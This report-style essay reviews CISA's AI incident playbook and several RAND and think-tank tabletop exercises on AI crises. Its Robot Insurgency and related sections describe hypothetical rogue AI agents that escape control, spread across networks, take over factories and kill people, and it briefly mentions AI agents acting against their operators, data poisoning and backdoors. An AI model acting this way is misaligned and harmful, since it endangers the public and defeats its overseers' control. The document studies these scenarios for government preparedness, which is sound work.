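Participation in JCDC is voluntary, and the playbook kept it so. Supporters think JCDC works because it is voluntary. Eric Wenger, a policy director at Cisco, told Axios that the exercises let companies look officials "in the eye" and assure themselves about how the government would use the information they shared. Officials and executives said the playbook came out of three and a half years of building such trust. If the law punished late or incomplete reports, a company's lawyers might well hold back the early, unconfirmed suspicions that are most useful to everyone else.

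Trust does less to encourage companies to share embarrassing facts. A company benefits from warning others about a flaw if they warn it in return, but it gains very little from announcing that its own staff exposed data. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a slide deck for a workshop at the US standards agency, distinguishes two activities that the playbook's checklists tend to blur. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among many parties to support learning and prevention. Incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated authority. The playbook has forms that look like incident reports, but it belongs under information sharing because submitting them is voluntary.

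*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a compulsory alternative. The provider of a frontier AI system, meaning one of the most advanced, would first write a "national security case" explaining why the system is safe to release. Any event that weakens a claim in that case would count as an incident. The provider would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it, and the agency could coordinate emergency containment and obtain the information it needs to investigate the cause.

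This would answer two of the questions that the June players faced, since it specifies when to report an incident and which body investigates it. But it would not have covered most of what happened to them, because the duty falls on frontier providers and the organisation in the scenario was a user with a bad spam filter and a forged model. The forger would probably not have filed a report, and a provider whose name the forger had used might have had nothing to report, because its own system was working normally. Compulsory reporting by developers and voluntary sharing by users therefore cover different incidents, and a government could reasonably want both.

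### The playbook since January 2025

CISA called the playbook a "living document", and Easterly promised that the agency would update it regularly. She left office with the outgoing administration six days later. Republican leaders in the Senate had called for abolishing CISA. Alex Levinson, Scale AI's head of security, told Axios that his company would keep sharing with its JCDC partners even if the programme ended, which suggests that some of the trust between companies could last without the agency's involvement.

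The January 2025 text still appears to be the only public edition. A September 2025 copy of CISA's web page described the playbook in the future tense and under its old title, eight months after publication. A living document would be expected to have a more current page, but an outdated page proves little about the work on the playbook itself.

No company or agency seems to have said publicly that the playbook helped it through a real incident. This is weak evidence that the playbook has failed, because companies share such information on the understanding that it stays private, so a success might never be made public.

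The government has also opened or proposed other channels. The AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's policy programme of July 2025, called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center under the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. *AI Integrity* (2026) objects that the centre would serve critical infrastructure sectors that use AI but leave out the companies that develop the most advanced systems. The objection is fair. The older playbook was broader, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI contributed to it and CISA addressed it to developers as well as users.

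An executive order of 2 June 2026 then created a further route. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026) explains that the order provides for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Treasury is to set it up with the NSA and CISA, and it will coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. This overlaps with the playbook's checklist for vulnerabilities and much less with its checklist for attacks. The Treasury is also responsible for the security of the financial sector, the subject of the September exercise, but this is a coincidence, and it would be wrong to count the order among the exercise's results.

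CISA itself announced a framework called ANCHOR-CI in July 2026 to expand information sharing with the owners of critical infrastructure, according to Edwards (2026), in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*. None of these schemes is a new edition of the playbook. The 2024 exercises were supposed to clear up confusion about where to report an attack, but a company with a poisoned model may now have more places to choose from.

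CISA has changed too. It had about 3,400 federal employees when the playbook came out. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*, reported that by October 2026 the agency was rebuilding after staffing cuts and had set a yearlong schedule for reviewing its capabilities and reporting progress. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported that CISA was missing from public discussion of the new task force. A voluntary system relies heavily on the individual staff who take the calls, and the list of contacts that Romans valued in 2024 is presumably now well out of date.

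Researchers outside the government still consider the main task unfinished. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) calls for playbooks that set out what each party should do, based on its role. For example, an organisation that uses AI might disable an affected application, while the provider revokes access to the model and the target of an AI-enabled attack contacts the police. This is close to the coordination that CISA had in mind in June 2024, before the focus of the playbook became information sharing.

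### An attacker in every module

The players in the June scenario faced only incidents caused by an adversary, involving poisoned data and a forged model. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works for US intelligence agencies, divides AI incidents into intentional and unintentional ones. Its intentional list includes poisoned data and hidden backdoors. The June scenario included no unintentional incidents, which In-Q-Tel lists as events such as user error, data that drifts away from what the model learned, and "unauthorized decisions" by the AI.

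The most serious omission is an AI agent that acts on its own against its operators' wishes. Adding one would have changed nearly every decision in the exercise. A spam filter or chatbot acts only when it receives a message, so the players could talk for an hour without making matters worse, but an agent might keep copying files or sending orders while they talked. They would need to know within minutes which accounts it could use and who was allowed to disable those accounts, and they could not still be making reporting decisions on day 64.

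Investigation would also be different. In the June scenario, the players could hope to find and remove a foreign object, such as a batch of false examples or a forged file. When a genuine model does something nobody asked for, there may be nothing foreign to find. The cause may lie in how the developer trained the model, in which case the company with the best evidence also has the most to lose from the findings. Restarting becomes harder too, because a clean copy of the model could misbehave in the same way.

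It would be unfair to blame the planners of the June 2024 exercise for much of this. Romans said that it explored "threats we are seeing now", and few organisations then gave AI agents much freedom. That was already changing when the playbook came out. An early commentary by a former official of Homeland Security and Cyber Command, CyberScoop's *CISA's AI cybersecurity playbook calls for greater collaboration*, opens with autonomous agents entering organisations in growing numbers. Regular updates to the playbook were the obvious way to keep up, but the government dealt with the problem in a separate text, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which is also voluntary.

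The scenario also left out attackers who use AI agents, although Romans had told Axios in 2024 that hackers could use AI to speed up their attacks and mount more of them. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert of 30 November, reported numerous such incidents at US federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. It found that attackers using these tools rely on the same techniques as before but move faster and hit more organisations. The playbook's attack checklist should still work for any one of these intrusions, but the number of victims filling it in at the same time would cause strain. A tabletop built around two months of trouble at one organisation gives officials no practice in choosing whom to help first.

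## RAND's exercise on a cyberattack by rogue AI agents

In 2025 RAND, an American non-profit research organisation with long ties to the Pentagon, ran an exercise in which AI agents carried out a cyberattack on their own. Every incident in CISA's June 2024 scenario had a human attacker. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, describe four runs in which players advised the President on a deadly cyberattack without at first knowing who was behind it. The players' preferred response depended on who was responsible, and much of what they wanted to do required tools and plans that the government didn't have.

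### The "Day After" method

RAND developed the format in the early 1990s for the US Air Force, which wanted to know how American strategy should change as more countries acquired nuclear weapons. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) reports four series of exercises. The 239 participants came from the Pentagon and other departments, Congress, research institutes and the press. Teams of six to 12 acted as senior advisers holding the sort of meeting that might come just before one with the President.

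Each exercise had three steps. On "The Day Of", the team faced a change in the nuclear balance, such as a new nuclear power brandishing its weapons. On "The Day After", the team faced the aftermath of the use of a nuclear weapon in the same crisis. The exercise then went back months or years to "The Day Before", when the team considered what the government could do to prevent the crisis or limit the damage. At every step the team wrote a decision memo for the President. Ending in the present is the best feature of the design, because players consider prevention right after finding out what they lacked.

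Millot and colleagues decided against a review of published work because it would have covered only people who publish, against interviews because they would have taken too long, and against a questionnaire because it might have produced percentages that looked more precise than they were. They also rejected two-sided gaming, in which a second group plays the new nuclear power, because each game might have taken a different course, making the players' actions impossible to compare. Instead, everyone plays the American side, and the scenario determines what the adversary does. The researchers claimed no statistical relevance for their results and wanted only to find the main schools of thought in Washington.

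The first of the four series, with 143 participants, concerned the loss of central control over the Soviet nuclear arsenal. As with a rogue AI, no single authority commanded the source of the danger. Most players leaned, rather unhappily, towards staying out because they saw no vital American interest at immediate risk. Staying out isn't an option for a government whose own water and power systems are under attack.

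In 1995, at the Pentagon's request, RAND applied the method to attacks through computer networks. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes six runs of a scenario set around 2000, in which Iran threatens Saudi Arabia and the attacks reach information systems in the United States. The designers had also considered a Chinese operation against Taiwan, but expected senior players to find the Persian Gulf more familiar (methodology chapter). More than 170 people took part, some as senior as four-star officers and chief executives.

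Those players ran into problems that came up again 30 years later. They had no adequate way to tell an attack from an accident or a system failure. They widely agreed that the government had to decide who was in charge, and that this person should be in the Executive Office of the President. They broadly agreed that a dramatic step such as shutting down an infrastructure would not work as a defence, and some doubted that anyone could do it during a crisis. Two years after their exercise, Eligible Receiver 97 showed that the Pentagon still had little ability to detect an attack.

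### The Infinite Potential series

RAND now uses a shorter version of the method in Infinite Potential, a series of exercises on crises involving artificial general intelligence (AGI). People often define AGI as AI that can perform every intellectual task at least as well as a human, though researchers disagree about the definition. Smith and colleagues argue that AGI's effects are too uncertain for the government to deal with mainly through laws and rules made in advance. They think policy will probably develop through crises, so officials should at least prepare for those.

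The argument is plausible, and the history of the Pentagon's cyber defence supports it. But the new format emphasises prevention less than the old one, because "The Day Before" used to be a fixed step and players now work backwards from the crisis only in some runs.

An exercise takes two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. In the Robot Insurgency runs, they played members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level National Security Council committee that debates options and makes recommendations to the President. The facilitator played the National Security Advisor and chaired the meeting. In each of the two turns, an expert briefs the players on the crisis and answers their questions. The players then discuss what they want to achieve and which of several courses of action, prepared by their staffs in the scenario, would achieve it. They speak for the interests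 of the office they hold in the game but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it.

RAND sets its scenarios 12 to 18 months in the future and tells players to assume that technology, politics and foreign relations have otherwise changed little. The Robot Insurgency scenario takes place in late 2025 or early 2026, which was less than a year away for groups that met from spring 2025 onwards. The short interval keeps players from inventing convenient new agencies or defences.

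After the second turn, the facilitator asks the players to reassess the advice they gave in the first. A notetaker records the issues on which the discussion depended, the capabilities and playbooks that players wanted, and any needs that the discussion only implied. Some of the needs in the published results are therefore RAND's interpretation rather than players' requests.

The format is short, which has let RAND repeat it many times. Rich Girven of RAND said the team had completed 52 runs by October 2025, using nine scenarios and totalling more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a run, that is an average of about 13 to 14 players per run. By August 2026, RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page put the number of simulations in the "hundreds". Girven says the exercises are meant for preparedness rather than prediction.

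*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six runs of the first scenario RAND wrote up, which does not involve an attack. In it, China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then announces that it has already passed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the US government for support. As in the Robot Insurgency, players' views of the main danger determined whether they treated China as a rival or a partner. Those who worried more about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

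Other scenarios in the series cover a Chinese cyber advantage and an AI-generated virus. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) discusses the virus scenario. The series has also reached serving officials. In May 2026, Sunnylands, a retreat centre in California, held a meeting with RAND that included a "cyber surprise" exercise and brought together senior security officials from six federal agencies, congressional staff and leaders of AI companies (Sunnylands, 2026).

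### The Robot Insurgency scenario

In the first turn, a large cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the United States. The attack affects cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. Examples include self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. A fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks in other countries. The committee has to recommend a response although nobody knows who is responsible. The options include shutting down digital systems and taking military action to deter or defeat states that appear to be involved.

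The second turn takes place a week later. Players get confirmation that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems around the world and have begun to act on their own, for example by taking control of factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

Smith and colleagues wrote the scenario to cover both a massive cyberattack that uses AI and a loss of control over AI, because a rogue agent would have to act through computer networks, at least initially. They "chose to lean into" loss of control, while acknowledging that the form it might take is unclear. Several of the work's donors, including Open Philanthropy and the investor Jaan Tallinn, are well known for their concern about catastrophic risks from AI. RAND gives its donors no influence over findings, and the rogue agents are in any case an assumption of the scenario rather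 than a finding.

The players also had more reason to suspect an AI than a real committee would. They were taking part in an exercise from a series about AGI, and the published summary of the first turn already mentions shutting down systems "to contain AI agents". Real officials might spend far longer considering human attackers.

### The players

RAND held the four runs over two months and slightly adjusted the scenario and the courses of action along the way to sharpen the discussion. The groups differed much more from run to run than the scenario did.

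| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Only 17 of the 50 players had worked in government at these levels, and 11 of those 17 were in the fourth run, which made that group much like the committee it was simulating. In the third run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts and none had been a principal. Smith and colleagues usually report how many runs discussed a point but not which ones, so readers can't tell whether a concern that arose in two runs came from former deputy secretaries or from junior researchers. Points that came up in all four runs are therefore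 more convincing, although four short runs can't establish how a real committee would decide.

The choice of agencies may also have affected the results. RAND invited current officials from the Pentagon, the departments of State, the Treasury and Commerce, and the intelligence agencies. The Department of Homeland Security is not on this list. When players wanted to know which infrastructure to protect, they had to start from Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Smith and colleagues also do not mention any players from the companies that would have had to switch machines off.

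### What the players needed to know

According to Smith and colleagues, the players' recommendations depended on seven issues:

1. who had carried out the attack, and whether China was involved;
2. what similar attacks might follow in the coming days;
3. which particular machines the government could shut down without shutting down all of them;
4. which vulnerable infrastructure to unplug;
5. which social and economic measures would reduce the threat, and what effects they would have;
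6. how the public would respond;
7. what a rogue AI wanted, and how to communicate with it.

Players in every run worried about further attacks. They said that not knowing whether more were coming would push them to respond more aggressively and to put more weight on prevention, even if the preventive measures were themselves disruptive. This is understandable but dangerous, because the pressure to act would be strongest in the early days, when officials knew least about whom they were acting against.

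The seventh issue arose only in the second turn. Players thought they needed to better understand a rogue agent's motives and psychology before they could communicate with it. This makes sense because deterrence and negotiation both assume an opponent that wants something and can expect to lose it. But the scenario gave them no evidence of any motive, and a government could waste time looking for demands behind behaviour that had an ordinary technical cause.

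### Attribution and the problem of China

Attribution came up in every run and shaped the players' recommendations more than any other issue. They said that an attack by China would be an act of war and would call for an assertive response to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, the United States would need China's cooperation quickly to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading.

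Players judged these responses incompatible because the United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait or the South China Sea while asking it for close cooperation on network security. In the first turn, players didn't know enough to choose well between the responses.

Either choice could be a mistake. If Washington mobilises against China but a rogue agent is to blame, Beijing may see American forces moving towards Taiwan while its own networks are failing, and might reasonably conclude that the United States caused the failures. It would then have little reason to share technical data, and the agent would have more time to spread. If Washington asks for help but China is the attacker, American officials might reveal which systems had failed and how little they understood, and lose days they needed for military preparation. Smith and colleagues don't report that the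 players compared these errors. The first looks harder to correct, because a government can limit what it tells a suspected attacker but can't easily persuade a rival to forget a mobilisation.

The dilemma may be less absolute than the players thought. Adversaries have cooperated on shared dangers before. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 while each had nuclear weapons aimed at the other. The players wanted officials to set up a similar back channel to China on rogue AI before any crisis, and they wanted options for deterring China and other states from taking advantage of the emergency. A government with both could more easily prepare for one explanation without ruling out the other. Large military movements would still be a problem, since no government could fully explain them away in a private message.

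The exercise could not test any of this, because nobody played China. Millot and colleagues gave up two-sided play in 1993 so they could compare groups, and RAND's current exercises also have players on only one side. This matters little for most of the questions in the Robot Insurgency, but whether the United States can prepare for war and still get help depends on how Chinese officials would interpret its actions, and the American players could only guess at that.

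Even if players knew that AI agents had carried out the attack, they would not necessarily know who was responsible. They wanted a reliable way to find the agents' origin or owner and to tell whether the attack was accidental or intentional. If the agents were a Chinese military tool that had escaped, China would be responsible and would also be the best source of information on how to stop them. If they had escaped from an American company, other governments might suspect the US government of an attack, and the United States would have to try to prove that it had lost control of the agents.

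The scenario also made attribution easier than it would be in practice by giving players the answer a week after the attack. In Solar Sunrise, the FBI took almost four weeks to reach two teenage hackers. A real committee might get only a probability from its analysts, and other analysts might disagree. RAND may give players a rapid means of attribution in future runs to see how much it would help them. Testing one that is sometimes wrong would be at least as useful.

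### Measures that don't depend on the culprit

Players couldn't count on quick attribution, so they looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, which they called "no-regret" responses. They proposed strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and making plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles.

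This is probably the most useful idea to come out of the exercise, because it lets a committee act before it has answered the hardest question. The name is too optimistic, though. Isolating a data centre is the right precaution against either a Chinese intrusion or a rogue agent, but hospitals and banks may depend on it, and officials would certainly regret cutting it off if it turned out to be clean. The other two measures take time. An organisation can close some holes in its defences within a day, but strengthening them thoroughly takes months, and a plan for neutralising robots is of limited use if officials start writing it after robots have killed people. Officials should therefore do most of the work on the list before a crisis.

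### Shutting down machines that other people own

Players in all four runs wanted to shut down infected machines and cut critical infrastructure off from attack, but doubted that the government could do it. Players in 1995 had considered shutting down a whole infrastructure and mostly dismissed the idea. The 2025 players had the same doubts about a general shutdown, but wanted a targeted one that would switch off only the riskiest machines.

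To carry out a targeted shutdown, officials would have to know which machines were installed where, which of them shared the weakness the agents were exploiting, and what would stop working without them. Players didn't have a strong understanding of which infrastructure needed defending, let alone of individual machines. Private companies build, sell and operate most of this equipment, and players pointed out that the government would have to work through them. Players also noted that many robots may be imports. American officials could therefore end up asking a Chinese manufacturer to disable its products during a crisis that might involve China.

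The next step is to stop the machines. Sending a remote command is quick, but a compromised robot may not respond. Some players therefore suggested building a physical switch into each machine, which is more reliable but much slower to use because a person has to reach every machine. The discussion also pointed to the need for manual backups, so that people could keep a water plant running after disconnecting its software.

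In two of the runs, players worked backwards from the crisis and raised further objections to shutdown switches. They worried about security and civil rights, and about whether the government could work with so many companies. The security concern is serious because a switch that lets an official stop every delivery robot in a city would let an intruder do the same. A government that required such switches could therefore create a weakness for the next attacker to use. Physical switches largely avoid this danger, which is another argument for them where speed matters less.

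### Missing capabilities and playbooks

The players' highest priorities included a detailed response plan. They wanted to be able to identify, track and shut down compromised systems, and believed the United States had neither thought this through nor built the means to do it. They also prioritised more resilient infrastructure and rapid analysis of AI models.

Rapid analysis would mean quickly capturing copies of the rogue agent, studying how it worked and developing countermeasures. Players weren't sure who should do this. They noted that most people with the right skills work in private companies, and some suggested a standing arrangement with AI laboratories in place of a government team. The laboratories probably know more, but one of them might be investigating its own product. The government would also need data from the owners of the affected networks, because its own access to those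 networks is limited.

In the second turn, every group assumed that the agents had heavily compromised critical infrastructure, perhaps beyond easy recovery. Players asked for backup systems that could take over in areas such as finance, food and health care. Every group also wanted international cooperation, and players asked for plans to start it quickly. Surprisingly, players in only one of the four runs pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications too. If so, officials couldn't trust their calls to Beijing, allies or robot manufacturers, and almost every other recommendation would fail. Secure communications may therefore deserve a higher priority than being raised in only one run suggests.

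Some of the requests conflict. In every run, at least some players wanted a plan for continuing AI research and development during the attack, because they thought defence against AI would require AI. But officials would also be isolating data centres, which AI developers need. A playbook would have to specify which data centres stay connected and how to check that the defensive AI had not been tampered with.

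Two of the groups discussed what to tell the public but couldn't agree on what they wanted people to do. Some players favoured a kind of civil defence in which citizens might destroy dangerous machines. Others objected that crowds could wreck equipment that responders needed and make the damage worse. Both groups agreed that the government would need effective messages in either case, but it can't write them until someone settles the disagreement.

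Players in every run also wanted to strike back at the rogue agents but were unsure how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Smith and colleagues published these results in October 2025. A month later, one of the co-authors examined three extreme options in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025): a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools sent against the rogue AI. One government could in principle use such measures alone and on short notice. However, a high-altitude pulse would damage electronics over a very large area, including those of people and countries uninvolved in the attack.

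RAND plans further runs in which players receive some of the missing capabilities or criticise a draft playbook. This is sensible because players in the first four runs could ask for anything without giving anything up, so the results show what they wanted but not what would have helped. Smith and colleagues don't claim that the exercise has led to any change in government rules.

### Questions of doctrine

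A capability is of little use unless people know who may use it and when, which doctrine and law would have to specify. The players raised only part of this problem.

| Question | What the players said | Raised or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| How may the United States act against a rogue agent? | They suggested rules of engagement for such threats | Raised |
| How should government and companies carry out a shutdown together? | They wanted a mechanism but were unsure of its form | Raised |
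| What should civilians do? | They disagreed | Raised |
| Who may order a shutdown if the owner refuses? | No recorded discussion | Inferred |
| How much evidence does an order require? | They wanted faster attribution but set no threshold | Inferred |
| Is an attack without a human author an armed attack? | They discussed an act of war only in connection with China | Inferred |

The Principals Committee can only recommend, so the game ended before anyone had to order a shutdown or obey such an order. Many owners would probably cooperate if their machines were killing people. The hard case is a company whose machines still work normally and whose officials believe the government has identified the wrong model. Some of the President's older powers might apply. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, for example, allows the President to close facilities for wire communication after proclaiming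 a state or threat of war. Congress wrote it with telephones and telegraphs in mind, and it is doubtful whether it covers a factory robot.

A second difficulty is that if agents can copy themselves within minutes, a decision that has to pass through a committee and the President may come too late. Doctrine could let a named official isolate certain kinds of systems immediately for a few hours, and require higher approval to continue. This would be a serious power over private property, so it would be much better to debate its limits before an emergency.

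Players asked for better evidence but apparently not for a rule on how much is enough to act. A single standard for every measure would work badly. Disconnecting one data centre for six hours does limited and mostly reversible harm, so a reasonable suspicion might justify it. An electromagnetic pulse or a military strike on China would require near certainty. The players' "no-regret" category already separates measures that depend on attribution from those that don't. Doctrine would also need to classify measures by how much harm they do and whether officials can reverse it.

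Such a standard would also protect the people who give the orders. Before isolating a hospital's data centre on a 40% suspicion, an officer needs to know whether the organisation would consider the decision reasonable if the suspicion turned out to be wrong. Without that guidance, many officers would sensibly wait for more information.

The phrase "armed attack" matters because Article 51 of the United Nations Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". The article doesn't say who the attacker must be, and the United States relied on it in 2001 after the attacks by al-Qaeda, which was not a state. But al-Qaeda consisted of people with intentions. If an agent kills 26 people because of a fault in its training, the event has the effects of an attack but is caused in the same way as an industrial accident. One could reasonably judge it by its effects, since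 the victims need protection either way, but then a software failure might justify military force, which is a large step.

The classification matters more for the places where the agent runs than for fighting the agent itself, which has no rights under the Charter. A copy might run in a data centre in a friendly country without the government's knowledge. Isolating that data centre with the government's consent raises few legal problems, but destroying it without consent could be an attack on that country. Rules of engagement, the orders governing when and how forces may use force, would have to distinguish between these cases. The players were right to ask for such rules, because an officer can't work out this distinction during the emergency.

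The answer may also affect which powers the government can use at home. If the President's authority over communications depends on a state or threat of war, officials might be tempted to call an accident an attack to use that authority. Calling it an attack would then encourage everyone to look for an enemy. A separate emergency power for AI incidents would remove that temptation, but Congress would have to create it by statute.

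### An earlier point in the same crisis

In April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, ran another exercise at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. Its report, *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), describes a scenario opening with ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI laboratory may have lost control of an AI. Signs of foreign interference and vulnerable infrastructure then appear, along with the possibility that China has achieved AGI.

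Starting the scenario at the laboratory changes the decisions players face. In the second turn of the Robot Insurgency, the agents are already everywhere, and many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. In the institute's scenario, containment may still be possible, but officials have to decide whether to intervene in a private company based on intelligence that could be wrong. Its players had to work out how to verify that intelligence, what response would be proportionate and what the law allowed. Evidence is therefore central to the institute's exercise, whereas RAND's players could give it less attention once the scenario had confirmed the cause.

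The institute also assigned some players to represent American bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, and others to represent foreign actors including China. An American playing China is no substitute for a Chinese official, but at least someone was responsible for reacting to American moves. Smith and colleagues, however, give far more detail. The institute's account covers the themes of the discussion but not the decisions, so readers can't tell from it whether the teams facing a Chinese player found cooperation any easier.

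One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "nothing in place—no plan, no manual" for such events. RAND's players had reached much the same conclusion and wanted a detailed plan, but Huang doubted that anyone could write one that covered every possible threat. His objection holds for a single comprehensive playbook, but much less for a short one that specifies who can isolate a data centre, for how long and on what evidence.

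## RAND's exercises on a Chinese cyber advantage and an AI-generated virus

In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, players could not settle on a response until they knew who had attacked them. RAND's other scenarios keep much the same format but change the threat, which changes the questions players face. In Cyber Surprise, the dangerous AI system belongs to China, and players argue over what to do about it. In Viral Uplift, an accidentally released virus is causing a pandemic, so there is no attacker to punish. All of these exercises use a fixed scenario, whereas in July 2026 another institute had members of Congress play against an opponent that reacted to their moves.

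### Cyber Surprise

In 2026 RAND published a report on six runs of Cyber Surprise, a scenario in which China suddenly fields an AI system that outmatches American cyber defences. Girven had listed it in October 2025 among the scenarios RAND would write up next. The players preferred an aggressive response, and their options included acquiring or disrupting the Chinese model.

If the United States acquired a copy of China's model, American specialists could run it against their own networks to find and repair flaws. This would help only if they made the repairs quickly, because China would still have the original. Disrupting the model, for example by damaging the data centres where it runs, could deprive China of it for a while but would leave the flaws in American systems unrepaired.

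Theft and sabotage also interfere with each other. Copying a model secretly requires undetected access to the computers that hold it, and sabotage would reveal that access and probably end it. It is sensible to copy first and sabotage later, but this leaves American networks exposed in the meantime. A Chinese laboratory that expected theft could also plant a doctored model for thieves to find, like the counterfeit language model in CISA's June 2024 scenario.

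The players' preference for aggression is understandable, since waiting would leave the initiative with China. But the scenario assumes that American defences are too weak, so if the United States sabotages a Chinese data centre and China retaliates in kind, the United States will be fighting where it is most vulnerable.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China's Threat* argues more broadly against putting offence first, on the grounds that American cyber operations can't stop Beijing's campaigns or even reduce them much, and that neglecting defence leaves the country more vulnerable. This is persuasive about ordinary hacking, where a group that loses one server can rent another. But a single exceptional model is a more concentrated target, at least until China copies it to other sites. Disruption therefore makes most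 sense in the first days, and only if American intelligence knows where all the copies are, which would be hard to establish so soon after a surprise.

Defenders might also respond to faster attacks by speeding up their own defences. The US Army explored this in a tabletop exercise on a war in the Pacific, with executives from 14 technology companies. According to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*, the exercise led the Army to consider giving AI agents more autonomy, especially in wartime. Officials discussed a "risk continuum" policy, under which the degree of human involvement might vary with the situation. However, an agent allowed to disconnect systems by itself could disconnect the wrong ones, and a skilled attacker might try to make it do so.

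### Disclosure and allies

Players in Cyber Surprise also faced a dilemma over disclosing what the government knew. The companies that own the networks can't repair a flaw they don't know about, but a warning detailed enough to be useful might show Beijing what American intelligence had seen, and perhaps how. If the source was an agent or a tapped line inside the Chinese programme, the government could lose it when it most needed to know what the model would do next.

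The government could release patches without saying where they came from. Software companies publish patches all the time, so a few more would attract little notice, but dozens of urgent patches for obscure flaws in one week would be much harder to explain. A patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw and then use it against anyone who hasn't updated. Partial disclosure works best for a few flaws that affect a few owners, but the system in the scenario could presumably exploit many flaws and threaten many owners.

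Here the government holds secret intelligence that companies need, the reverse of the problem in CISA's exercises. A playbook for this case would have to specify who can release that intelligence to a port operator or a power company, and how quickly.

The players were also unsure how to work with allies. China, the partner that players most needed against a rogue agent, is the adversary here, so the question is how much to tell friendly governments. Those governments may run the same vulnerable software and would want a warning, but telling each additional one makes a leak more likely. Allies might help find copies of the Chinese model, but some could object to sabotage, especially if they expected China to retaliate against them. Washington would have to decide whether to consult them before acting, when they could still object, or afterwards, when they might already be under attack.

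The importance of these findings depends on whether AI could give a country such an advantage. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) observes that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations. An advantage in breaking into computers therefore does not necessarily bring an advantage in war. Sulmeyer identifies three characteristics that have confined most of these operations to tactical uses and expects AI to change all three, though not equally. RAND's scenario assumes China's lead, so the players' preference for aggressive measures is not evidence of whether AI could produce one.

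### Viral Uplift

RAND ran Viral Uplift far more often than the Robot Insurgency. Shenk and colleagues report ten exercises with a total of 119 senior government officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. Players faced a global pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus that had escaped by accident, while several states and non-state groups raced to acquire similar biological weapons.

Because the release was accidental, the players could not use deterrence to deal with the pandemic. They could still try to deter the states in the race, but threats work best against a government that has something to lose and can control its own programme, and poorly against a small group that doesn't expect to survive. Threats also do nothing to prevent another accident, and might cause one if a frightened government hurried its work or moved it to a less safe laboratory.

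The players' advice depended first on whether they regarded AI as a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats. If AI is a force multiplier, it mainly helps people who already had much of the skill needed to make a biological weapon. Governments know roughly where to look for these people, and existing controls on laboratories and materials remain useful. If AI is a game changer, people who previously had no chance of making a biological weapon could now make one, and there would be too many possible suspects for any intelligence agency to watch.

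That judgement bears on a second disagreement, over whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them. Restricting models becomes more attractive than watching suspects as the number of suspects grows. But the restrictions have to come before the public can download a capable model, because no government can recall every copy afterwards. According to a summary of Shenk and colleagues by the website ThinkTankWeekly, the exercises showed that containing advanced AI capabilities was "likely infeasible" and that both approaches were necessary, though difficult to govern. If containment probably won't work, restrictions on models can at best delay the spread of these capabilities, and the case for them depends on what governments do in the meantime.

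Players also had to weigh security against scientific and commercial progress. This trade-off is much harder during a pandemic, because scientists may need the same kinds of AI tools to develop vaccines and drugs. A blanket restriction meant to prevent another virus could slow treatment of the current one. A playbook could exempt named laboratories, but someone would have to draw up the list in advance, since officials would have little time to vet applicants during the crisis.

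According to Shenk and colleagues, recommendations also depended on where the thresholds for escalation and deterrence should lie. If American intelligence found that a hostile state had obtained a suitable AI model but had made nothing with it, possession alone would be weak grounds for a military strike, because the software also has legitimate uses. But waiting for proof of a weapon might mean waiting until after another accident. Doctrine would have to set these thresholds before a crisis, as with shutdown orders in the Robot Insurgency.

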